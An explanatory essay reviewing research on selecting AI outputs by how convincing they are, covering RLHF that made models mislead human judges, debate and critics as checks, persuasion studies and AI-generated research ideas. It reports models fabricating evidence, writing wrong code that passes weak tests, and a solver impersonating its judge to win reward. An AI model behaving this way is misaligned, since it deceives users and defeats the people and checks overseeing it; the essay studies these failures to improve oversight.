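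For QuALITY, the researchers taught Llama 2 7B, a small model, to choose an answer and argue for it. They then applied RLHF with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming problems, they first watched people check code and found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded a program in training if it passed the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

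The researchers then hired people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which were which. For QuALITY, 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question. They could consult the passage, and they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

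| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions doesn't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time on a yes-or-no decision, which is worse than chance.

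The judges used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, but a passage of 5,000 tokens takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so they could look up a line or two at most. Before RLHF, the model's errors were often easy to spot because it argued for one answer and ended with the other, or quoted something irrelevant. After RLHF, it argued consistently for its answer and invented more plausible evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a judge cited them as a reason for agreeing.

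The programs also became harder to check. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions, more tangled logic, and fewer of the obvious slips that people look for first. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on tests, and in the examples that Wen and colleagues describe, the wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the version from before RLHF passed 58.3% but had a mistake that was easy to find by reading the code. Training had selected for passing the kind of easy tests the judges wrote, so passing them had become a weak sign that a program was right.

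As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the oracle reward and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the training rewards. The flaws in the training rewards therefore seem to explain most of the damage, and two of those flaws were larger than the paper disclosed.

### What the reward model could see

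Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work, so they ran its code. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), appeared in ICLR's blog track. They noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This led them to find two problems in the QuALITY setup.

The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could score only how plausible the argument sounded. The language model did receive the story, but the code had cut it to under 500 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 86 to 88% of the questions. A model that answered all the other questions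 correctly and guessed on these would score at most about 57%. Training therefore had little room to improve accuracy, so it mainly improved the arguments.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, making three main changes. They used the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original model's accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

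To isolate the effect of the story, the researchers made the same cuts again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But even with the cuts, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, as it had originally. Some other change, perhaps the newer model or the reasoning step, had prevented this, and the researchers could not afford the runs needed to find out which. The missing story explains why the original model failed to improve, but may not fully explain why that model got worse.

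Wen and colleagues replied that common training software also cuts long inputs, and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer. They added that earlier experiments on QuALITY had also hidden the story from their judges.

The reply does little to defend the paper's claim that it studied RLHF as developers ordinarily practise it. The paper did not mention the cuts, its own human judges had the passage, and the judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as verified quotations. However, the setup is similar to a curator asking for ten summaries of a report they haven't read and keeping the one that sounds best. The curator and the reward model can reward accuracy only to the extent that accurate text sounds better.

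Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the setting with the task-specific reward model, or the training on programming problems, but they found that the limit on input length cut off the description in about 30% of the programming problems. The limit on output length may also have favoured dense code, which would make programs harder to read for reasons unrelated to human approval. They doubted that this explained most of the programming result.

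Without new human judgments, we don't know whether the 72% model's errors would be more convincing than before. Higher accuracy can outweigh some increase in how convincing errors are. If people's false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2% while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from 24% to 20%. But users would be less likely to spot any given error.

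### One adviser or two debaters

The judgments that trained the task-specific reward model came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). In a debate, two copies of a model that have read a science-fiction story argue for opposite answers over three rounds. A judge who has not read the story then chooses between them. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the adviser. In both conditions, software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had introduced this arrangement, mainly with human debaters.

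Khan and colleagues made the arguments more persuasive with best-of-n selection. A model wrote n versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, picked the version it rated most likely to persuade a judge. For the main results n was 16, which amounts to 1.8 nats of selection pressure per argument, or about 5.5 nats over three rounds, and a patient human curator could apply as much.

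| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The people with two debaters did almost as well as readers of the story, who scored 89% on these hard questions in the original QuALITY study.

As n increased, the judge became less accurate with one adviser and more accurate with two debaters. This happened because selecting more persuasive arguments helped wrong advisers more than right ones, but in debates it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

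Khan and colleagues measured these trends with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and their evidence from human judges is more limited. People were less accurate when judging debates between weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, which fits the upward trend for debate. The comparison is loose because those sessions used different questions. The researchers did not measure people's accuracy across a range of n for a single adviser.

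The downward trend also has a weakness, which Julian Michael raised in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The model judge accepted the lone adviser's answer about 90% of the time. Since its accuracy was 54%, it must have accepted about 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, therefore trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy, and trained models to win instead of picking among their samples. Training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but training lone advisers to persuade did not raise it. The evidence that an opponent helps therefore seems stronger than the evidence that selecting a lone adviser's arguments does harm.

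### Why an opponent changes the result

The scores from the model that picked the arguments varied much more among arguments for the wrong answer than among arguments for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that a debater defending the wrong answer has many bad arguments available, and that best-of-n discards the unpersuasive ones. Yano and colleagues found the same pattern in the scores of reward models.

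Verified quotations limit what a wrong adviser can invent, but not what it can leave out. People chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the adviser to reveal the key evidence against its answer. The adviser quoted real lines that seemed to support its case and avoided those that refuted it, and the judge could not tell whether contrary evidence existed. An opposing debater has a reason to quote the missing line. Debates failed mainly because the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly, which happened in 67% of the failed debates.

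This limits the advice to prefer samples that cite evidence. A curator who confirms that a quotation appears in the report knows it was not invented, but it may still come from the only paragraph that supports the wrong answer. To find what a summary leaves out, the curator usually has to read the report or hear from someone who has read it and disagrees with the summary.

Khan and colleagues also found that model judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations and least accurate when they saw only arguments. The arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers still used both in the main experiments because people find arguments with quotations more natural to read, and a curator would probably choose the same format for the same reason.

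In these experiments, as in Wen's and Chandna's, convincingness was a good guide to truth only when the selector could test the claims or hear an opponent. When Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model the story, selecting on its scores led to more right answers. When Khan and colleagues added an opponent, selecting for persuasiveness also led to more right answers, although the judges still hadn't read the story. Without the story or an opponent, selection made the arguments more convincing, but accuracy stayed the same or fell.

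Access to the source helps judges only if they can use it. Wen's human judges had the passage open but could not read it in three minutes. The programming judges had ten minutes and could run the code, but they also failed, because their tests resembled the ones used in training. A check works best if the selection has not already depended on it. For instance, someone who picks the summary with the most page references learns little by then counting them, and would learn more by opening the report at a page they chose themselves.

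Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reviewing earlier work, that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when judges can see the passage. Some of that advantage must come from debaters finding the relevant lines, which a search of the document could also do. Having an opponent also isn't enough by itself. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recall in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that early experiments with human debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on QuALITY when the debates lasted only one or two turns.

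### Debate without a hidden story

Michael and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to topics on which people already have views, because their judges had no strong opinions about the stories. Rahman and colleagues (2025) later tested such a topic in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asking people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after reading AI arguments. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consulting a single AI adviser. The single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

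*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people. It used little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, a proposed kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

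The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The people in that condition started below 50%, so guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points, more than half of the gain. Their final accuracy, 57.6%, was also far below the 88% that people reached in the debates about stories. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but one likely reason is that Carro's judges had no verified quotations. Khan and colleagues had predicted this kind of difficulty, writing that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of events.

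In these debates, people were right 61.3% of the time across the single-judge and group-discussion conditions combined, and 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. The confidence of a reader who has heard both sides is therefore a more useful signal than an AI's own confidence score, which was nearly useless in the trivia tournament.

AI judges benefited less reliably. When they started without any planted belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. After Claude Sonnet 4 heard from a lone adviser, its accuracy fell significantly, from 84.4% to 76.6%. It would have done better to ignore the adviser, and the same may sometimes be true of a knowledgeable curator.

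### Selecting with a critic

Most people who use a chatbot have a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer as a judge in a consultancy. The resemblance is imperfect because Khan's advisers had to defend a wrong answer in half of the sessions, while a chatbot normally argues for the answer it finds most likely and is right far more than half the time. An experiment in which the model chooses its own answer is closer to what a curator faces.

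Arcadia Alignment, a research group, ran such an experiment in 2026 with best-of-n selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and a weaker model judged them. The problems had checkable answers and came from programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. On the puzzles, going from one sample to best-of-20 raised accuracy by about 20 points. On the programming problems, the same selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. This is a clear case of overoptimization at values of n that a person might use.

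The researchers then had the model critique each solution, and the judge read both together. On the programming and mathematics problems, this lowered approval and raised accuracy. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the judge had to give its verdict in a single token, without reasoning, which probably made it easier to fool. Even so, asking for a critique of every sample before choosing may be an easy precaution for a curator.

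Putting samples side by side doesn't have the same effect. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. A curator comparing ten samples sees ten answers, but none includes criticism of the others.

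With a single solution and no critic, the solver in Kenton's study began to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that posed as the judge's own. By 60% through training, almost every solution impersonated the judge in this way. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak would have been 77.3% if the reward had come from the correct answers. Zhou (2026) likewise argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that when a model judges answers without a reference answer, its verdicts stop tracking correctness if training optimizes for them.

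Critics can mislead a judge too. In Kenton's early runs, the critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and used bold type and capital letters. A curator who asks for critiques should therefore expect some false objections, especially to correct samples.

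Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps, using five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The judge could see the problem and the proposed answer but lacked the ability to check the answer. In three pairs, debate reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 points compared with a lone adviser, and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct answers. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference. The critic in those pairs was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solutions much less often once it had a critique to read, and treated the critic's objections as evidence instead of verifying them.

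## Replies selected because they persuade

The judges who read debates and consultancies had to find the right answer to a question about a story, but people also talk to language models about matters of opinion, such as whether a tax should rise. A reply can change someone's mind on such matters even if its facts are wrong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, measured persuasion and factual accuracy separately. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, British adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and contained about seven replies from the model. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average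 final rating and that of a control group who had chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats.

### Picking a reply at every turn

The first experiment produced 56,283 conversations in which the researchers knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. They used these to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model that predicted, from the conversation so far, how much the whole exchange would change the person's mind. In the second experiment, a language model wrote 12 candidate replies to each message from a participant, who saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The third experiment used 20 candidates.

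This is best-of-n selection with the outcome measured as opinion change in real people, whereas Gao and colleagues used another model's score. The reward model's scores did not take accuracy into account. To measure accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and a version with web search to rate each claim from 0 to 100, counting those above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average rating of two professional fact-checkers. The ratings cover only what a reply states, so a reply is not marked down for omitting the decisive fact against its position.

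Picking the best of 12 replies applies 1.6 nats of selection pressure, and picking the best of 20 applies 2.0. As in Loom, the pressure adds up, reaching between 9 and 14 nats over six or seven replies. That is about as much as picking the best of 60,000 replies once.

### Results for open models

Hackenburg and colleagues tried this on the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, starting from base models that they tuned only for ordinary conversation. They also tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples. The examples were 9,270 dialogues from the first experiment that had changed people's minds more than expected. The table gives each method's average effect, in percentage points except for the number of claims. It also includes models that companies had already tuned, which the paper calls frontier models.

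| Method | Persuasion | Claims per conversation | Share of claims accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from 12, open models | +2.32 | +1.15 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning, open models | +0.26 (could be chance) | +0.42 | +4.89 |
| Picking from 12, frontier models | −0.08 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) | −1.20 (could be chance) |
| Picking from 20, frontier models | +0.80 | +0.32 (borderline) | −0.30 (could be chance) |

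Without persuasion training, the open models moved opinions by 7.3 points on average, so selecting persuasive replies increased their effect by about a third. The smaller model gained the most, with its effect rising from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as GPT-4o's in that experiment.

Picking lowered accuracy slightly and also added claims. If a conversation contained five claims and 75% were accurate, picking would raise the total to 6.15 and lower accuracy to about 73%. The participant would hear roughly 0.7 more true claims and 0.4 more false ones, a one-third increase in false claims.

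Fine-tuning, by contrast, made the Llama models more accurate but hardly more persuasive. They probably became more accurate because many of their training examples came from GPT-4o, a more accurate model. The researchers had dropped dialogues by the six least persuasive models, and many of those that remained were by GPT-4o, whose claims in the first experiment were accurate 85% of the time.

The reason copying successful dialogues didn't make the models more persuasive is less clear. How far someone's opinion moves depends heavily on the person, and the researchers could adjust only for what they had measured, such as age, party and initial view. The dialogues with the largest shifts may therefore have had unusually persuadable participants more than unusually good arguments, which would be regressional Goodhart with a large error. The reward model learned from failures as well as successes,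 so it had a better chance of distinguishing good arguments from persuadable participants.

The methods also work together. When the reward model selected among replies from the fine-tuned models, persuasion was as high as with selection alone, at 9.1 points for the smaller model and 9.9 for the larger. If the effects on accuracy add up, claims would still be about 2.7 points more accurate than at the start. Someone who has to select texts by how convincing they are would therefore benefit from improving the candidates first.

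### Why frontier models gained less

Selecting replies with a reward model did much less for frontier models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Averaged over the two experiments, it added 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models answer more consistently, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

The arithmetic of selection makes this plausible. If the candidates' true persuasiveness follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and its correlation with the reward model's scores is ρ, the expected gain from one pick is

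gain = cₙ · ρ · σ,

where cₙ is the average height of the best of n draws above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. Going from 12 to 20 therefore raises the gain by only 15%, while halving the variety among the candidates halves it. If n is 12, σ is 2 and ρ is 0.5, the gain is 1.63. If all the candidates say nearly the same thing, σ is close to zero, and reading a thousand of them would achieve almost nothing.

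The open models gained 2.32 points with 12 candidates, and the frontier models gained 0.80 with 20. Dividing each gain by cₙ gives a rough estimate of ρσ, which was about a third as large for the frontier models. This doesn't show whether the difference came from σ or ρ. In their supplement, the researchers compare the spread of the reward model's scores for each model, but a narrow spread can mean either that the replies were alike or that the reward model couldn't tell good ones from bad.

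The results do not support another possible explanation, that the frontier models had little room left to improve. In the third experiment, picking added more for the two most persuasive models (1.3 points for GPT-4.5 and 1.0 for the newer of two GPT-4o versions) than for the older GPT-4o (0.3 points). These differences are uncertain because each is based on a fraction of the participants.

The loss of accuracy shrank along with the gain in persuasion. Picking among samples can only help or harm if the samples differ. So if a curator asks a tuned model for ten answers and gets ten paraphrases, picking one is unlikely to do much harm.

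Selection that happened earlier can still affect such a curator. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but were tuned differently. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Both differences were much larger than those the reward model produced by picking among either version's replies. Nobody outside the company knows what changed in the tuning, so it is unclear whether OpenAI selected for anything like persuasiveness.

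Hackenburg and colleagues regard their figure for picking as a lower bound, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same instructions. The researchers had told the model to use one of eight strategies in each conversation, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts. The best and worst strategies differed by 3.8 points, so a reward model that could choose across strategies would have had much more varied replies to choose from. A curator can get the same variety by asking for drafts in different styles. This increases both the possible gain from picking and the possible harm, since the most persuasive strategy also made the strongest models least accurate.

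### More claims and more false ones

That strategy was to present information. The model had instructions to lead with facts and evidence, favour things the person was unlikely to know, and cite specific studies. This strategy had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values and long periods of listening to the person were less effective than the plain instruction.

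The paper explains this by information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, density correlated with persuasion at 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The interval around the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the size of the correlation is very uncertain.

Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. When the newer GPT-4o followed the information strategy, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With the other strategies it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Participants therefore received roughly nine inaccurate claims per conversation instead of two. The information strategy also lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. This is probably because a model asked for 25 unfamiliar facts soon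 runs out of those it can state reliably and starts citing statistics and studies that it can reproduce only partly.

Claim density explains only part of the gain from selection, however. In the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. For frontier models in the third experiment, the same calculation accounts for about 0.1 of the 0.8 points gained. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as how well a reply answered the person's objection. The kind of claim matters too. In the third experiment, a strategy that stressed how many other people agreed was slightly less persuasive than the plain instruction, even though it produced about 12 claims per conversation and the plain instruction produced 4.

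Persuasion and accuracy can rise together. Among models that the researchers had tuned in the same way, those trained with ten times as much computation were 1.8 points more persuasive, and their claims were about 5 points more accurate. A model that knows more can be both more convincing and more often right. Accuracy fell when the researchers pushed a given model towards persuasion, either by instructing it to persuade or by selecting its more persuasive replies.

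To estimate how persuasive conversations could be when model, strategy, personalization and reply selection were combined, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which combinations would persuade best. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Each prediction came from a version trained without that conversation, which guards against the winner's curse. The 500 conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, or almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one.

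### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Selecting replies for persuasiveness could increase false claims because they persuade better than true ones, or because they are a by-product of whatever makes replies persuasive. The researchers tested the first possibility by telling the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever a fabrication would be more convincing than the truth. Its share of accurate claims was 2.5 points lower than with the ordinary information strategy. It was also 0.7 points less persuasive, though that difference could be due to chance. The result is compatible with a gain in persuasiveness of at most about 0.3 points.

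This supports the view that falsehood was a by-product, but it is a weak test of whether lies persuade, because the two groups of participants heard arguments of similar accuracy. The model's claims were accurate 73% of the time when it was allowed to invent anything and 75% of the time when it was not.

The comparison across all the conditions is better evidence. In the third experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion and each inaccurate one with only 0.01, so nearly all of the gain seemed to come from accurate claims. There was no sign in the other experiments that false claims helped either, though the conditions also used different models, and better models make fewer mistakes. If the pattern holds, a person who has picked a convincing draft could remove its false claims without making it much less convincing.

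### Wording that wins agreement

Confident wording may account for some of the persuasion that the number of claims doesn't explain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. They chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10 points) than for right ones (3.5 points), where the human persuaders already succeeded 85% of the time. People got 70% of the questions right when they took the quiz alone and 55% when Claude argued for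 the wrong answer.

The researchers then looked for wording that could explain Claude's lead. They counted hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely" and "totally", which leave no room for exceptions. Claude used more maximizers than people did, and persuaders who used more of them won more agreement. Claude's heavier use of maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of its nearly 8-point lead. Hedges and boosters did not predict success. Neither did length when the researchers analyzed all the factors together, although Claude wrote about five times as much as the human persuaders.

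These are associations, and Liu and colleagues warn that they counted words without looking at how people used them. In a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, maximizers were again associated with persuasion, but DeepSeek used them more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. The result still fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowd workers overlooked errors in assertive answers. It also suggests that cautious phrases hurt persuasion less than one might fear. A curator could leave hedges alone and be suspicious of samples that contain maximizers such as "completely".

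Flattery may also make replies more persuasive. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, it was the strategy most associated with success. People who reported on a questionnaire that they enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion best.

### Growing warier

The effect of persuasive wording may not last. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders on the first question but lost about 1 point with each further question, so most of its lead had gone by the tenth. DeepSeek began 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 per question, while the human persuaders did not decline. The models' decline came mainly from questions on which they argued for the wrong answer, where Claude lost about 1.6 points per question. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, Claude's success rate with that person dropped from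 72.6% to 60.5%. People seem to have noticed that Claude was arguing for a wrong answer and remembered this on later questions.

Repetition may have helped the models persuade people. Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count the repeated rhetorical devices in each conversation, and it found about five in the models' conversations and three in the human ones. These counts deserve some caution because a language model made them.

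Jones and colleagues found that people trusted their advisers from the start and grew warier of a wrong one only when they learned the right answers. When participants got this feedback, an adviser that was always wrong won 56% of its first disagreements and 35% of its fourth.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether people grow warier without being told the correct answers, but the choice of questions probably explains much of this. Jones and colleagues chose early questions so that participants were confidently wrong about half of them, which made participants' own confidence useless for judging the adviser. Quiz takers who already knew some of the answers could use them to catch a bad argument, as a curator can on topics they know.

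The reward model learned from people who had spent only a few minutes with a model, and the researchers tested it on people in the same position. If it kept choosing the same kinds of reply for the same person, its 2.32-point advantage might shrink, at least where that person could catch the errors.

### A picker that predicts other people

In these experiments, the reward model picked replies by predicting how a stranger would react, and it was trained on thousands of measured changes of opinion. A curator choosing for themselves has only their own reaction to go on, and may be wrong about what caused it.

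The experiments give some reason to expect that the two kinds of picking favour similar texts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models information about the participant, such as age, party and the reasons for their initial view. This made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, which suggests that people differ less than expected in what persuades them. If so, a reply that persuades strangers will often persuade the curator too.

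The reward model was meant to select for persuasion, and it did. Accuracy fell because the scores did not account for it, so the loss was more a side effect of selection than a failure of the proxy. But a curator who wants the truth and picks the most convincing sample is using persuasion as a proxy for truth, so the loss of accuracy is the error they care about.

The samples also differ. All 12 candidates argued for the same position, so picking could change only the supporting claims. A curator who asks a factual question may get samples that reach different conclusions, so their pick can make the answer itself wrong. But the curator also sees all the samples, while the participants saw one reply at a time. If three drafts give three different figures for the same statistic, a curator who compares them knows that at least two are wrong. A reward model that scores each reply separately for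 persuasiveness doesn't make that comparison.

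## Research ideas judged before and after they are carried out

A curator can often check the claims in a persuasive reply the same day, but may wait months to learn whether a research idea works. Until then, a curator choosing the most promising of twenty ideas from a model has only the proposals to judge. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University had researchers rate a set of ideas from written proposals, then paid researchers to carry some of them out.

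### Ratings of untested proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each propose a new way of prompting language models. The researchers chose among seven topics, such as safety or mathematics, and spent 5.5 hours on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the competing proposals. For each topic, it searched for related papers and produced 4,000 short ideas, and software removed near-duplicates, leaving about 200. Claude then expanded ideas into full proposals and ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

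The researchers took the 49 AI proposals that the model ranked highest, matched by topic to the human ones. Si also picked 49 by hand from the model's output, and only 17 of these were in the top-ranked set. Choosing 49 out of roughly 1,400 distinct ideas applies about 3.4 nats of selection pressure, as much as best-of-75.

A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which ones a person had written.

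| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI proposals' higher novelty scores were statistically significant in every test, while the differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could be due to chance. Si's picks scored higher than the model's on every measure, so one person's taste was a decent guide to what other researchers would like.

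Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their ratings of excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed 56% of the time on whether the idea belonged near the top or the bottom, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) shows that the comparison was also uneven, because the AI side sampled heavily while each person contributed one idea. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their submissions in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compared the most impressive of many AI ideas with fairly typical human ones. This makes it a poor comparison of people and machines, but a good test of what happens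 to ideas after heavy selection on paper.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to turn the proposals into finished projects. Each received a random idea from a topic they knew, without learning its source. They could adjust the experiments but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average and delivered code and a four-page paper. In a new round of blind reviews, 58 researchers then scored the results.

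| Average score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After being carried out, the 19 human ideas kept their scores on every measure except the overall score, which fell by 0.63 points. The 24 AI ideas lost between 1.05 and 1.98 points on every measure and ended up scoring lower than the human ideas. With so few projects, that final gap could be due to chance, but the difference between the two drops is too large to dismiss.

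Some of the fall in scores would probably have happened even if the ideas had not been carried out. The 24 AI ideas had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while both sets of AI proposals in the earlier study averaged about 5.5. Ideas that drew generous reviewers the first time tend to score lower the second time. This could account for about half a point of the 1.88 that the 24 ideas lost on effectiveness, and less than that on novelty.

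Scores given before the ideas were carried out barely predicted scores given afterward. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement among the AI ideas it was −0.32, so proposals that excited reviewers more tended to be rated slightly less exciting once carried out. The samples are too small to rule out a modest positive relationship, but these results give a curator no reason to trust a high early score.

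The written reviews help explain the gap. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that their score depended on it. After the experiments, they could see that a method barely beat a simple one, or that nobody had compared it with the usual alternatives. Some of the AI proposals also included plans that were hard to carry out. One impressed its reviewers with a plan to have native speakers judge the results, but the researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead. Another relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. But the drop was just as large when Si and colleagues left out the six AI ideas whose human evaluation was dropped.

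The study can't show whether selection caused the drop. Nobody carried out AI ideas drawn at random, so the selected ideas may have been better than the model's average idea, no better, or worse. If they were better, their high scores were just overstated. The ideas were all about prompting and came from a model released in 2024, and a newer model's ideas might hold up better.

### Proposals that copied earlier papers

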